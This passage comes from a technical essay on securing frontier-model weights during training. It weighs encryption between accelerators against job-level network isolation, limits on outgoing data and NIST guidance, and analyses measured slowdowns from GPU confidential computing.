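| SC-7(10) | Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave |
| SC-7(21) | Each enclave stays in one facility, with no direct network link to other enclaves |

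SC-8(1) explicitly covers accelerator links such as NVLink, so encrypting only the traffic between servers would not be enough. Under a separate requirement, the accelerator must lock the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and must finish encrypting outgoing data before restoring the host's access. Accelerators must also verify one another's identity, without relying on the host, before they exchange data.

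SL5 requires the accelerator to control its own isolation, which current products do not do. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the protected environment in the server's processor. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the processor.

SC-7(10) uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclave, as a safeguard in case everything else fails. The limit holds even if an intruder has taken over the enclave unnoticed. The draft gives no figure for it, but developers are to set it low enough that copying the weights out would take impractically long. This works only if the weights are much larger than the results that legitimately must leave the enclave, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not.

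Encrypting traffic between chips is useful even in a guarded building with no outside connection and a limit on outgoing data. The data limit does not stop a technician from recording an internal link and carrying the recording out, or reveal a manipulated switch that alters gradients. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require both this outer boundary and encryption within it. Their draft supports internal protection, but it doesn't suggest that developers could relax the boundary in return.

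#### Training across several sites

The one-facility rule could be the most disruptive of the three controls. Any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices that someone carries from one site to the other. Ordinary data parallelism cannot work this way, because accelerators at the two sites would have to combine their gradients after every training step, which is 8,640 times a day if a step takes ten seconds. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule. The one alternative they mention, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning that exchanges gradients once a day by courier.

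The reason for the rule is doubt about encryption over long distances. For other traffic between facilities, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The draft expresses uncertainty about whether even this would withstand a state adversary, and it invites evidence that could change the requirement. It relies on encryption to protect traffic between chips, but not to let weights travel freely between sites.

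The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether operators can verify that approved programs cannot be combined to leak data. Its list of open questions omits how much encryption between accelerators would slow training.

### Why supporters expect the cost to be small

Supporters of internal protection need that slowdown to be small, and they expect dedicated hardware to keep it small. Several designs for the server network use such hardware. In sRDMA, the network card does the encryption. Xing, Hsu and colleagues claim that data transfers keep RDMA's native performance under Bedrock, their system of access checks in switches. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* describes a way to encrypt RDMA traffic in a programmable switch, although it doesn't deal with attackers who alter or replay packets.

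The structure of AES-GCM gives some support to this expectation. The encryption itself handles each 16-byte block of data independently, so hardware can work on many blocks at once. The tag is more awkward. In simplified form, the sender multiplies the first encrypted block by a secret number *H*, adds the next block, multiplies by *H* again, and so on. For three blocks, this gives

tag = ((*C*₁ × *H* + *C*₂) × *H* + *C*₃) × *H*

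Each multiplication has to wait for the one before it, and Lee and colleagues argue that this keeps GPUs from using their parallel processors for the tag. But the same expression can also take the form

tag = *C*₁ × *H*³ + *C*₂ × *H*² + *C*₃ × *H*

A circuit that stores precomputed powers of *H* can do these multiplications in parallel, so its speed depends largely on how much chip area the designer gives it.

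Lee and colleagues nevertheless measured severe slowdowns on GPUs that encrypt their traffic today. A supporter can reply that the slowdowns result from how current products encrypt, and that future accelerators could include encryption circuits in their links. Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach chip makers while new designs are still open to change, because such features take years to develop and customers cannot add them later. The encryption circuits would have to match the bandwidth of the links and add very little fixed delay, since tensor parallelism would repeat that delay many times in every training step.

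## The case for stopping at the job boundary

Supporters of a boundary-only approach also want to protect the weights, but they would have the operator do so by isolating the job when it starts and guarding whatever crosses its boundary. They would not encrypt or check traffic between the job's own machines because, they argue, this takes accelerator time and does little against an intruder who already controls one of those machines.

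### The argument and its premises

The machines in a training job have no data that must be kept secret from one another. They hold parts of the same model, run the same program for the same developer, and in sharded data parallelism even send one another the parameters. Two customers of the same cloud, by contrast, may be competitors.

The machines also have to exchange data freely. Permitting each pair separately in an all-to-all among 1,024 accelerators would take 523,776 permissions, and a single rule admitting the whole group would have the same effect. Checks between members therefore block nothing in normal operation, yet they add time to every transfer. Supporters conclude that checks belong at the job boundary, where there is unwanted traffic to block.

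The point about time does not apply when the accelerators have other work to do during a delay. The point about free exchange is exaggerated for many layouts. Suppose a job divides 1,024 accelerators into 16 expert-parallel groups of 64, and each accelerator also combines gradients with its counterparts in the other 15 groups. Each accelerator then has at most 63 + 15 = 78 partners. The network could block its traffic to the other 945, or 92% of the job, without affecting training.

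Blocking that traffic would protect less than the percentage suggests. In this layout, the 64 accelerators in a group together hold a complete copy of the model, so an intruder on one of them could try to collect the whole model from the partners it may contact. To prevent this, the network would have to restrict what a machine may read from its partners, not just which partners it may contact. Rules about which pairs may communicate would help more in a job that also uses pipeline parallelism, where an accelerator's partners hold only some of the layers.

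Rules for pairs also need upkeep. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. When a spare machine replaces a broken one, an operator with a job-wide boundary admits one machine to the group. With rules for pairs, the operator would have to replace up to 78 permissions for every accelerator in that machine.

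### How operators isolate a job

The common methods all assign the job a number. The operator enters this number into the network's equipment when the job starts, and every packet then carries it.

On InfiniBand this number is the partition key. A central program called the subnet manager gives each network card a list of the partitions it belongs to. According to NVIDIA, this central control keeps individual machines from changing the network's settings at will. The key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the partition and one gives the type of membership. The receiving card drops any packet whose key doesn't match its list. Full members can talk to every member of the partition, but limited members can talk only to full members. Machines in a training job need full membership, while limited membership suits clients of a storage server that have no reason to contact one another. Switches can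 check the key too, which helps when an intruder has taken over a machine and its card.

Ethernet isolates traffic with virtual networks. VLAN, the older kind, marks each packet with a 12-bit number, which allows about 4,000 separate networks. VXLAN uses a 24-bit number, which allows about 16.8 million, and wraps the original packet inside a new one. Broadcom (2026) lists both as ways to separate the customers of an AI cluster.

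Walker, Khalsa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Perimeterization*, describe the procedure for Slingshot, a supercomputer network made by their employer, HPE. Ordinary Ethernet traffic, including RDMA, carries a VLAN tag there, while Slingshot's own protocol uses a 16-bit number. For the latter, the procedure has four steps:

1. The network's management software reserves a range of numbers for a customer or a job scheduler, such as 2000 to 2199.
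2. It sets a filter for these numbers on each switch port that leads to one of the customer's machines.
3. The scheduler assigns a number from the range to each program it starts.
4. The switches compare every packet with the filter where it enters or leaves the network.

A number can cover a whole customer, one job or a single program within a job. If two programs in the same job need to communicate, they share an additional number. Storage and other common services have published numbers, which the operator sets up once rather than for each job.

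Ultra Ethernet, a standard for AI and supercomputer networks first released in June 2025, makes the job part of the network protocol. A network endpoint is roughly a network card, although one card can contain several endpoints. *The New AI Networks* (Bennett and Patel, 2025) explains that each endpoint belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints that have the same job number. A trusted service creates and ends the jobs.

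Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), who wrote the standard, describe a somewhat looser arrangement in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*. In their account, an endpoint has a table with one entry for every job running on its machine, and it passes an incoming packet only to processes of the job whose number the packet carries. So one endpoint can apparently serve several jobs, using the table to keep them apart. The difference hardly matters to a developer whose job has whole servers to itself.

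Storage and similar services do not belong to any one job, so Ultra Ethernet does not use the job number to address them. It uses the number only to check that the sender has permission. Linux developers discussing the *Ultra Ethernet driver introduction* (2025) describe this check on memory access as optional. Operators who rely on a job boundary should make sure the check is turned on, because a shared service creates an opening in the boundary of every job that uses it.

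The three methods divide the work between set-up and transmission in much the same way:

| Network | Once, at set-up | On every packet |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | The subnet manager enters partitions into cards and, if required, switches | The receiving card compares the partition key with its list |
| Ethernet with virtual networks | Management software sets filters on switch ports | The switch compares the network number with the filter |
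| Ultra Ethernet | A trusted service assigns the job number | The receiving endpoint looks up the job number in its table |

Even if a job doesn't restrict traffic between its members, every packet is checked, including those the members send each other. But the check covers only one short header field, whatever the packet contains, and doesn't distinguish between members.

Someone who taps a cable can read these numbers, and someone who controls a switch can write them onto forged packets. Hoefler and colleagues point to Ultra Ethernet's optional encryption as the defence against such tampering in transit. Without encryption, the boundary is only as reliable as the switches and cards that enforce it.

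An attacker can also get into a machine without going through the training network. Most servers contain a small management processor, which administrators use to restart or update the server over a separate network. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could move from this processor to the server. They add that GPU memory can still hold one customer's data when the next customer's job starts. An operator therefore also has to isolate the management network, and clear a machine's memory before releasing the machine to another job.

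### What NIST recommends

NIST's guidance for supercomputers comes close to the argument for stopping at the job boundary. It builds on *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which divides a supercomputer into four zones for access, management, data storage and computing. Users enter through the access zone, and training jobs run in the computing zone.

SP 800-234, the security overlay for supercomputers, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to these zones. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May 2026. It tailors 60 controls and aims to be "performance-conscious". The draft of May 2025, which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) titled *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, gives this advice on internal traffic:

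| Control | Advice in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| AC-2 | Users can reach only the computing machines that the job scheduler has assigned to them |
| CA-9 | Connections between a job's processes on different machines can count as authorized if they stay in the computing zone |
| IA-2 | After logging in with several factors, a user can move between machines under the same identity without doing so again |
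| AC-4 | If inspection would slow a large data flow, operators can inspect a copy and let the original pass |
| SC-8 | Encrypting internal connections "may not be practical at this time", and private networks without outside routes can take its place |

Inspecting a copy of the traffic adds no delay, but it reveals a harmful packet only after the original has arrived. Private networks are already in use at the University of Memphis, for example, where nobody can reach the cluster's computing machines directly from outside. The *Network Security Policy* of NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois, describes a zone with intrusion detection on all links in and out. Inside the zone, the centre records which machines communicate but does not inspect their traffic.

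This guidance only partly supports the boundary argument. Guo and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving internal traffic unencrypted, and they expect that better hardware may remove it. They do not claim that the traffic needs no protection. They also start from NIST's moderate baseline, which covers systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and note that a system with several customers may need its own overlay. A developer who expects a foreign state to try to steal its model faces a greater threat, for which the SL5 standard requires encryption between chips.

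The more recent draft on AI data centres is Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239, which NIST published in July 2026 and opened for comment until 25 September. It keeps the four zones and places both NVLink and InfiniBand in the computing zone, but sets no rule on encrypting the traffic there. Some of its advice favours a strong boundary. It recommends that operators strengthen the access zone, which connects the data centre to the outside world, and mentions that high-security centres can limit how fast data passes through the gateways.

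Other parts of the draft count against relying on a boundary. Guo and Tomlinson think firewalls are often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and equipment tampered with before delivery. They recommend zero trust, which assumes an intruder is already inside and continuously checks the identity and permissions of every user, device and program. They believe this can prevent theft of a model even after an attacker has compromised one component. That seems too optimistic for training, because an accelerator in a sharded job receives the parameters as part of its normal work and would pass every identity check while doing so.

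Guo and Tomlinson also recommend monitoring how processes communicate with one another, which could expose an intruder without delaying packets. Someone who favors stopping at the job boundary can accept this advice, because monitoring doesn't change the data exchanges.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A boundary also lets the operator limit how fast data leaves the job, as the SL5 standard requires. A model with 500 billion parameters of two bytes each has 1 TB of weights. One network port of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second, so the weights could leave through it in 20 seconds. If the operator limits all outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, the same transfer takes about 11.6 days.

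| Limit on outgoing data | 200 GB of weights | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| None, one 400 Gb/s port | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 100 MB/s | 33 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 2.3 days | 11.6 days |
| 10 kB/s | 231 days | 3.2 years |

No such limit could apply inside the job. In plain sharded data parallelism, each accelerator collects almost the whole terabyte in every training step, so a single step would take more than eleven days at 1 MB/s. Legitimate traffic inside the job includes the weights that the limit is meant to hold back, while legitimate traffic across the boundary can be mostly logs and measurements, which are far smaller.

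Keeping legitimate traffic that small takes some planning. Training software saves copies of the model in case of a failure, and these contain the weights, so they have to be stored inside the boundary. Logs can also exceed the limit. If 10,000 machines each send 100 bytes of measurements per second, they use up the full 1 MB/s, so the operator may have to summarize the data before it leaves. Once training ends, the finished model needs a separate, supervised way out.

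The limit has to apply to the job as a whole. If each of the 10,000 machines could send 1 MB/s, together they could move the terabyte out in 100 seconds. An attacker could also shrink the model first by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses precision but cuts the transfer time from 11.6 days to 2.9. Or an attacker might send data at a tenth of the permitted rate, taking 116 days, to avoid notice. The limit therefore gives the operator time to discover a theft, but is of little use unless someone examines the outgoing data.

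### Which attackers each measure stops

Encryption comes in two forms that protect against different attackers. Link encryption, such as the MACsec standard for Ethernet, protects data on one cable at a time, and each switch decrypts the data before sending it on. End-to-end encryption protects data all the way from sender to receiver, so the switches forward the contents without decrypting them. Google's PSP protocol and Ultra Ethernet's encryption are both end-to-end.

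| Attacker | Job segmentation | Link encryption | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same network | Stops access to the job | No protection | Stops reading and forging |
| Someone who taps a cable | No protection | Stops reading and tampering | Stops reading and tampering |
| Someone who controls a switch | No protection | No protection | Stops reading and tampering, but not blocking or delaying packets |
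| A cloud operator who controls the host machines | No protection | No protection | Works only as part of confidential computing |
| An intruder on one of the job's machines | Confines the intruder to the job | No protection | No protection for data that the machine handles |

The table assumes that the encryption detects changes and covers the part of the network under attack.

Segmentation works well against other customers and is the first defense most of them would encounter, but it does not stop them from slowing the job down. Walker and colleagues point out that Slingshot's partitions share physical switch ports, as virtual networks generally do, so heavy traffic in one partition can still congest equipment that another needs.

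The boundary approach has no defense within the network against a cable tap, because the tap sends no packets for a filter to block. Encryption solves this problem completely if the keys stay secret. A manipulated switch is worse for the boundary approach, because the switch may be one of the devices that enforce the boundary. Link encryption also fails against a manipulated switch, since the switch holds the keys to every cable attached to it.

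Encryption offers little protection against an intruder on one of the job's own machines, because that machine holds the keys. If the intruder alters a gradient, it still arrives with a valid authentication tag, and the receiving accelerator adds it to the sum. If each pair of machines has its own key, the intruder at least cannot read data travelling between two other machines or impersonate either of them.

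Ultra Ethernet gives up part of this advantage to save memory. According to Bennett and Patel, one key can serve a whole secure domain, which is a group of endpoints that encrypt their traffic together, and the network cards derive a different key from it for each flow. An endpoint therefore stores the same amount of key data however many partners it has, according to a talk from ETH Zurich (2025). But someone who extracted the shared key from one card could derive the keys for the other flows too, so the design depends on trusted hardware in every card. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list use cases with several jobs in one secure domain, where a stolen key would expose more than one job.

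Supporters of the boundary argue that an attacker is more likely to get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee than through a cable, and that such an attacker could read encrypted traffic too. Encryption would then add overhead to every training step and protect mainly against taps and manipulated switches, which locks, guards and inspections also address. Whether the protection justifies the overhead depends on how likely each attack is. Guo and Tomlinson list insiders, flawed software and tampered hardware among the threats but give no probabilities for them.

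The boundary approach also leaves a job exposed to an intruder on one of its machines. Segmentation keeps the intruder out of other jobs, and a limit on outgoing data slows theft of the weights, but neither restricts what the intruder can do inside the job. Checks on the contents and purpose of each transfer might, so they remain an option for people who doubt that encryption is worth its overhead.

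### When one job fills the cluster

The largest training runs may use a whole cluster, leaving hardly any machines outside the job boundary. Walker and colleagues describe a supercomputer with more than 10,000 computing machines, whose operator used network partitions to separate users from administrators and sensitive work from the rest. A developer using a similar cluster for a single run still benefits from isolating the administrators, but has no other jobs to keep out.

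A larger job also has more machines through which an attacker can enter. If each machine independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised during the run, a job with 100 machines has about a 1% chance of containing at least one compromised machine, and a job with 10,000 machines has about a 63% chance. Real compromises are not independent, because machines that run the same software share its flaws. This makes a run with no compromised machines more likely than this calculation gives, but one flaw could also give an attacker every machine at once.

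Supporters of the boundary reply that developers can split up work that does not need the whole cluster, such as experiments, tests of finished models and smaller training runs, and give each job its own boundary. But the main training run would take about twice as long with half the accelerators, a far greater slowdown than most estimates for encryption in the examples considered so far.

Another reply relies on physical protection. A developer that is the only user of a building can keep strangers away from the cables and inspect the equipment, which makes taps much harder. This does not help against a switch that someone tampered with before delivery, or a technician who abuses authorized access. It also does not protect the cables between sites when a training run covers several. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connections between data centres expose internal networks to public infrastructure,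 where attackers could intercept or alter the traffic. Guards cannot watch hundreds of kilometres of cable, so a developer that trains across sites has to encrypt those connections even if it leaves the traffic within each site unencrypted.

Control of outgoing traffic is the most convincing reply, because it works better when one job has the cluster to itself and the job boundary is also the edge of the cluster. No other customers need fast external connections, so the operator can keep the number of exits small and strictly limit their combined traffic. An intruder who controls many machines inside may still need days or weeks to get the weights out over the network. However, the limit doesn't prevent sabotage, which requires no outgoing data.

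## What encryption costs between accelerators

Measured slowdowns for protected traffic between GPUs range from about 11% of a training step to a factor of more than 40. The largest come from a university study in which the encryption had to run as ordinary GPU programs. The smaller come from companies that tested NVIDIA's actual protection, including on GPUs with encryption circuits in their links. The company tests are closer to what a developer would experience today, but much of the slowdown in them seems to have little to do with encrypting the links.

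### The emulation by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues used plain data parallelism to train two ResNet image classifiers, two versions of the language model BERT, and two of GPT-2. With four GPUs, a protected training step took 8.68 times as long as an unprotected one on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

They explain the slowdown by counting cryptographic operations. In each of the 2(*n* − 1) rounds of a ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs, every GPU encrypts one piece of data and decrypts another, which makes 4(*n* − 1) operations. A step usually contains several all-reduces, because the training software collects gradients in batches called buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. With *k* all-reduces per step, each GPU therefore performs

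4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations. ResNet-50 needs 5 all-reduces per step and GPT-2-XL needs 142. With four GPUs, that makes 60 operations for ResNet-50, whose steps took 3.29 times as long, and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL.

Small buckets make sense without encryption, because the first all-reduces can run while the backward pass continues. Gradient exchange then took at most 2.6% of a GPT-2-XL step. With encryption, every additional all-reduce adds another round of cryptographic work, so Lee and colleagues tried larger buckets. They measured the cost per all-reduce on two GPUs:

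| Gradients per all-reduce | All-reduces per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

With 430 MB buckets, encryption overhead fell by 90%. On four GPUs, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Even larger buckets eliminated only one more all-reduce and made each remaining one much slower.

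These figures are not fully consistent. Nine all-reduces of 430 MB carry less than 4 GB, while every other row carries 6 to 7 GB. The paper also reports that larger buckets made the protected four-GPU step 7.31 times as fast, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times rather than 3.03. Larger buckets clearly help, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

All these slowdowns were measured in an emulation. NVIDIA had described how its GPUs would protect traffic between them, but had not released drivers for training on several GPUs inside one protected virtual machine. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote the encryption, decryption and tag computation as ordinary GPU code. They acknowledge that NVIDIA's hardware may have dedicated circuits for this work.

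The study checked its emulation against real protection on a single H100. The emulated running times for the two ResNet models were within 16% and 13% of the real ones, and those for BERT and GPT-2 differed by 1.3% on average. But a single GPU exchanges protected data only with its server's processor, so the check didn't cover transfers between GPUs, which cause most of the slowdown in the study.

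The emulated encryption ran at roughly estimated speeds of little more than 1 GB per second. On two GPUs, a ResNet-50 step took about 200 ms without protection and 1.97 times as long with it. Excluding encryption by the server's processor, about 160 ms of the added time went to 20 cryptographic operations, or 8 ms each. ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters, so each operation handled about 10 MB. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 510 GB per second between two B300 GPUs with NVIDIA's link encryption turned on.

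The workload also inflated the slowdown for GPT-2-XL. Because memory was limited, each GPU processed only one text per step before exchanging about 6 GB of gradients. Developers can let each GPU process many texts between exchanges. With 32 texts, the same added time per exchange would make training take about 2.3 times as long, instead of 41.6 times.

Sharded data parallelism, which suits large models better, slowed down relatively little even in the emulation. Training GPT-2-XL this way took only five collective operations per step, and protection made each step 21% longer on two GPUs.

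### Whether the cost grows with the number of GPUs

Lee and colleagues conclude that the cost of encryption grows linearly with the number of GPUs. The number of operations does, but a larger ring also divides the array into smaller pieces. Suppose each operation takes a fixed time *f* plus the time to encrypt one piece, which is *S*/*n* bytes at a speed of *c*. The total for one all-reduce is then

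time = 4(*n* − 1) × *f* + 4(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S*/*c*

The two parts grow very differently:

| GPUs | Operations per all-reduce | Fixed part, relative to two GPUs | Part that depends on size, relative to two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 1,024 | 4,092 | 1,023 | 2 |

The cost therefore grows linearly only if the fixed part dominates, as it did in the emulation with its default buckets. Raising the data per all-reduce from 44 to 123 MB increased the cost by only 8%, which suggests that about 95% of the cost at 44 MB was fixed. Lee and colleagues explain that the GPU can encrypt additional data in parallel until all its processors are busy. With 430 MB per all-reduce, the fixed share was at most about 60%, so adding GPUs should raise the cost more slowly.

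The results for different numbers of GPUs fit this interpretation. From two GPUs to four, the added time tripled. From four to eight, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL rose from 41.6 times to 81.8 times, so the added time roughly doubled, assuming the unprotected step stayed the same length. Over that same increase from four to eight, the added time would have been multiplied by 2.33 if all the delays were fixed, and by 1.17 if they all depended on size.

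A tree would need fewer rounds in a large group, but in these small groups, Lee and colleagues found that training took 1.81 times as long with a tree as with a ring. A GPU in the middle of the tree has to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the result for a third, while the rest wait.

### Measurements on real servers

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested NVIDIA's real multi-GPU protection in June 2026. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models under confidential computing. They used two servers, one with eight H200 GPUs from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation and one with eight B300 GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation.

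On each server, they fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Full fine-tuning adjusts all parameters. LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

| Model and server | Method | Throughput lost | Resulting increase in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200 | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22% |
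| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200 | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300 | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300 | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

The H200 results are more surprising because an H200 server lost about as much throughput as a B300 server, even though only the B300 server encrypts the links between its GPUs. According to NVIDIA, in multi-GPU mode, Hopper GPUs such as the H200 encrypt only their traffic with the server's processor.

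Verma and Drean also timed exchanges between GPUs. Protection added 10–15 µs to each small exchange on the B300 server and 9–13 µs on the H200 server. Large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth on B300 and 94% on H200. Link encryption probably isn't the main cause of the delay, which is nearly the same without it, but it may explain some of the additional bandwidth loss on B300. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA's firmware does extra set-up work for every operation in confidential mode, but only NVIDIA could confirm this because the firmware is closed.

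The exact percentages warrant caution. The two servers trained different models, so the table does not show whether protection slows Hopper or Blackwell more. Verma and Drean ran each training setting once with protection and once without. In most cases they took the median over 80 to 100 steps, which smooths out variation within a run but not between runs. Variation between runs can be large. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe a test that showed a 16% performance loss until they restarted the machine, and a 2% loss afterward.

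The tests also switched all the protections on and off together, including encryption of the server's main memory, so they can't isolate the effect of any one part. Tinfoil sells confidential computing and would benefit from reporting low losses, but the 18–32% losses it reported don't favor its product.

### Why the links cannot explain most of the loss

Lost bandwidth can lengthen a training step by at most the percentage it lengthens the transfers. Links that keep 89% of their bandwidth make large transfers take 12% longer, so a step consisting entirely of such transfers would also take 12% longer, but full fine-tuning on the B300 server took 27% longer. On the H200 server, the upper limit is 6%, and the measured increase was 22%.

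The fixed delay per exchange probably doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. If the job used sharded data parallelism with three exchanges per layer, a 15 µs delay on each would add 3.6 ms to every pass through the model, or 0.4% of a one-second step. Verma and Drean do not give their step length, but a step would have to be extremely short for this delay to account for the loss.

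A more likely cause is the path between the server's processor and its GPUs. The processor sends a GPU a stream of commands, each of which launches one calculation. In confidential mode, these commands must go through a protected channel. Verma and Drean found that this raised the time per launch on the B300 server from 7.4 to 26 µs, and roughly doubled it on Hopper.

The processor normally issues launches ahead of the GPU, so slower launches delay training only when the calculations are short. Suppose a job runs 1,000 calculations of 20 µs each. At 7.4 µs per launch, the processor stays ahead and the GPU finishes in about 20 ms. At 26 µs per launch, the GPU waits for each launch and takes about 26 ms, 30% longer. If each calculation took 100 µs, the slower launches would make almost no difference.

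This could also explain why LoRA slows down more than full fine-tuning. LoRA produces far fewer gradients to exchange, so its overhead should be smaller if overhead depended on the amount of traffic between GPUs. But LoRA still needs most of the same commands, and it gives the GPU less work to do between them.

Software can avoid many of these launches by recording a sequence of calculations as a CUDA graph and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test that imitated a model producing text on one B200, Asad and Grunseid found that protection made each step take 2.41 times as long with separate launches, but 1.04 times as long with a single graph. Repeating this comparison in a real training job would show how much of the slowdown there comes from launches.

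Data transfers between the processor and the GPUs also slow down. The GPU cannot read the protected virtual machine's memory directly, so encrypted data has to pass through a shared buffer. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second on a B300 server. The slowdown hardly matters for training text, which is small. But some developers save GPU memory by keeping part of the training state in the server's main memory. If they moved 100 GB per step, the transfer would take about 9 seconds instead of 1.8.

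Confidential mode makes the cause of a slowdown harder to find. NVIDIA turns off detailed timing of GPU programs in this mode because the timings could reveal secrets to an attacker. Testers therefore have to infer much of what happens from the total running time.

### Results for mixture-of-experts training

The newest measurements include a mixture-of-experts model. Asad and Grunseid, who work at another company in the field, Confidential.ai, trained two of its own models on a server with eight B200 GPUs:

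| Model | How the GPUs divided the work | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, dense, 16-bit | Tensor parallel | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, dense, 8-bit | Tensor parallel | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts | Expert parallel | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, exchanges data mostly through all-reduce operations, while the mixture-of-experts model mostly uses all-to-all operations.

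These losses are smaller than most of Tinfoil's. Differences in models and software could explain this, as could the dense model's long steps, since fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of the time when each step involves more computation.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. They measured these exchanges on four of the B200 GPUs:

| Measurement | Without protection | With protection |
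|---|---|---|
| All-reduce bandwidth | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
| All-to-all bandwidth | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |

The paper reports a 10% bandwidth loss for both collectives, but its own numbers imply losses of 16% for the all-reduce and 13% for the all-to-all.

Even with these higher percentages, lost bandwidth alone doesn't explain the training results. An all-to-all that keeps 87% of its bandwidth takes about 15% longer. To make the whole step 11% longer, exposed all-to-all traffic would have to take up about three quarters of the step. In the AMD tests described earlier, all-to-all traffic took 13.5–24% of a step when all the experts were in one server.

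Lost bandwidth can't explain the whole slowdown for the 8-bit dense model. Its step became 24% longer, while the measured bandwidth loss would lengthen an all-reduce by only 19%. Asad and Grunseid suggest that exchanges take up more of the step because 8-bit arithmetic shortens it, but without protection, the 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one.

Slow launches may therefore contribute here too. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch when eight GPUs ran in confidential mode. At that rate, the GPUs would have to wait for about 8,000 launches to account for the extra 0.24 seconds in the mixture-of-experts step. The paper doesn't report how many launches a training step contains.

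Tests of trained models answering queries also show that a mixture-of-experts model can slow down without any encrypted links between GPUs. Yin and Wang ran several models on a single B300, where the mixture-of-experts models lost 25–28% of their throughput and the dense ones lost 13–14%. Small, frequent transfers between the processor and the GPU caused the losses. For one of the mixture-of-experts models, a change to the scheduling software reduced the loss to about 5%.

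With several GPUs, the performance loss from encryption depends on the type of exchange between them. Asad and Grunseid served one mixture-of-experts model with partial tensor parallelism and another without any. As the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the first model's loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5%, because its all-reduces grew with the input, while the second model's loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. This is weak evidence because the models and the number of GPUs also differed, but it suggests that a developer who needs encryption should use as little tensor parallelism as the model allows. The same may well apply to training.

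All of these tests used a single server. They show that protection doesn't severely slow an all-to-all among eight GPUs on accelerator links, but larger groups send more, smaller messages, and each may incur the fixed delay.

### Why encryption conflicts with in-network reduction

Encryption can also slow an all-reduce by ruling out in-network reduction. In a ring all-reduce across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its array. With in-network reduction, each GPU sends its array to the switch about once and has more of its processors free for training.

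A switch cannot correctly add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM, as a small example shows. Suppose one GPU encrypts 1 by XORing it with the secret number 6, and another encrypts 2 with 5. Both results are 7. The switch would add them and get 14, and decrypting 14 with both secret numbers gives 13 instead of 3. The authentication tags would no longer match either.

NVIDIA resolved this conflict differently in its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Hopper treats the NVLink switch as trusted and sends it readable data, so in-network reduction still works. Blackwell encrypts data from GPU to GPU, and the switch has no keys. Verma and Drean report that confidential mode therefore turns in-network reduction off, and the GPUs go back to a ring or tree.

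Losing in-network reduction can slow training much more than the bandwidth loss from encryption. Suppose exposed all-reduces take 10% of a step when they use in-network reduction. Without it, they would send 1.75 times as much data at 89% of the bandwidth, which would nearly double their duration and make the step about 10% longer. If the same 10% went to all-to-all operations, which don't use in-network reduction, the step would become only about 1% longer.

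An all-to-all loses little under encryption because the switch has nothing to add up. It only forwards the data, which it can do without reading the contents. The minor exceptions are in mixture-of-experts models, where encryption would prevent a switch from copying a token that has to reach several GPUs, or from adding up the results from the token's experts on the way back.

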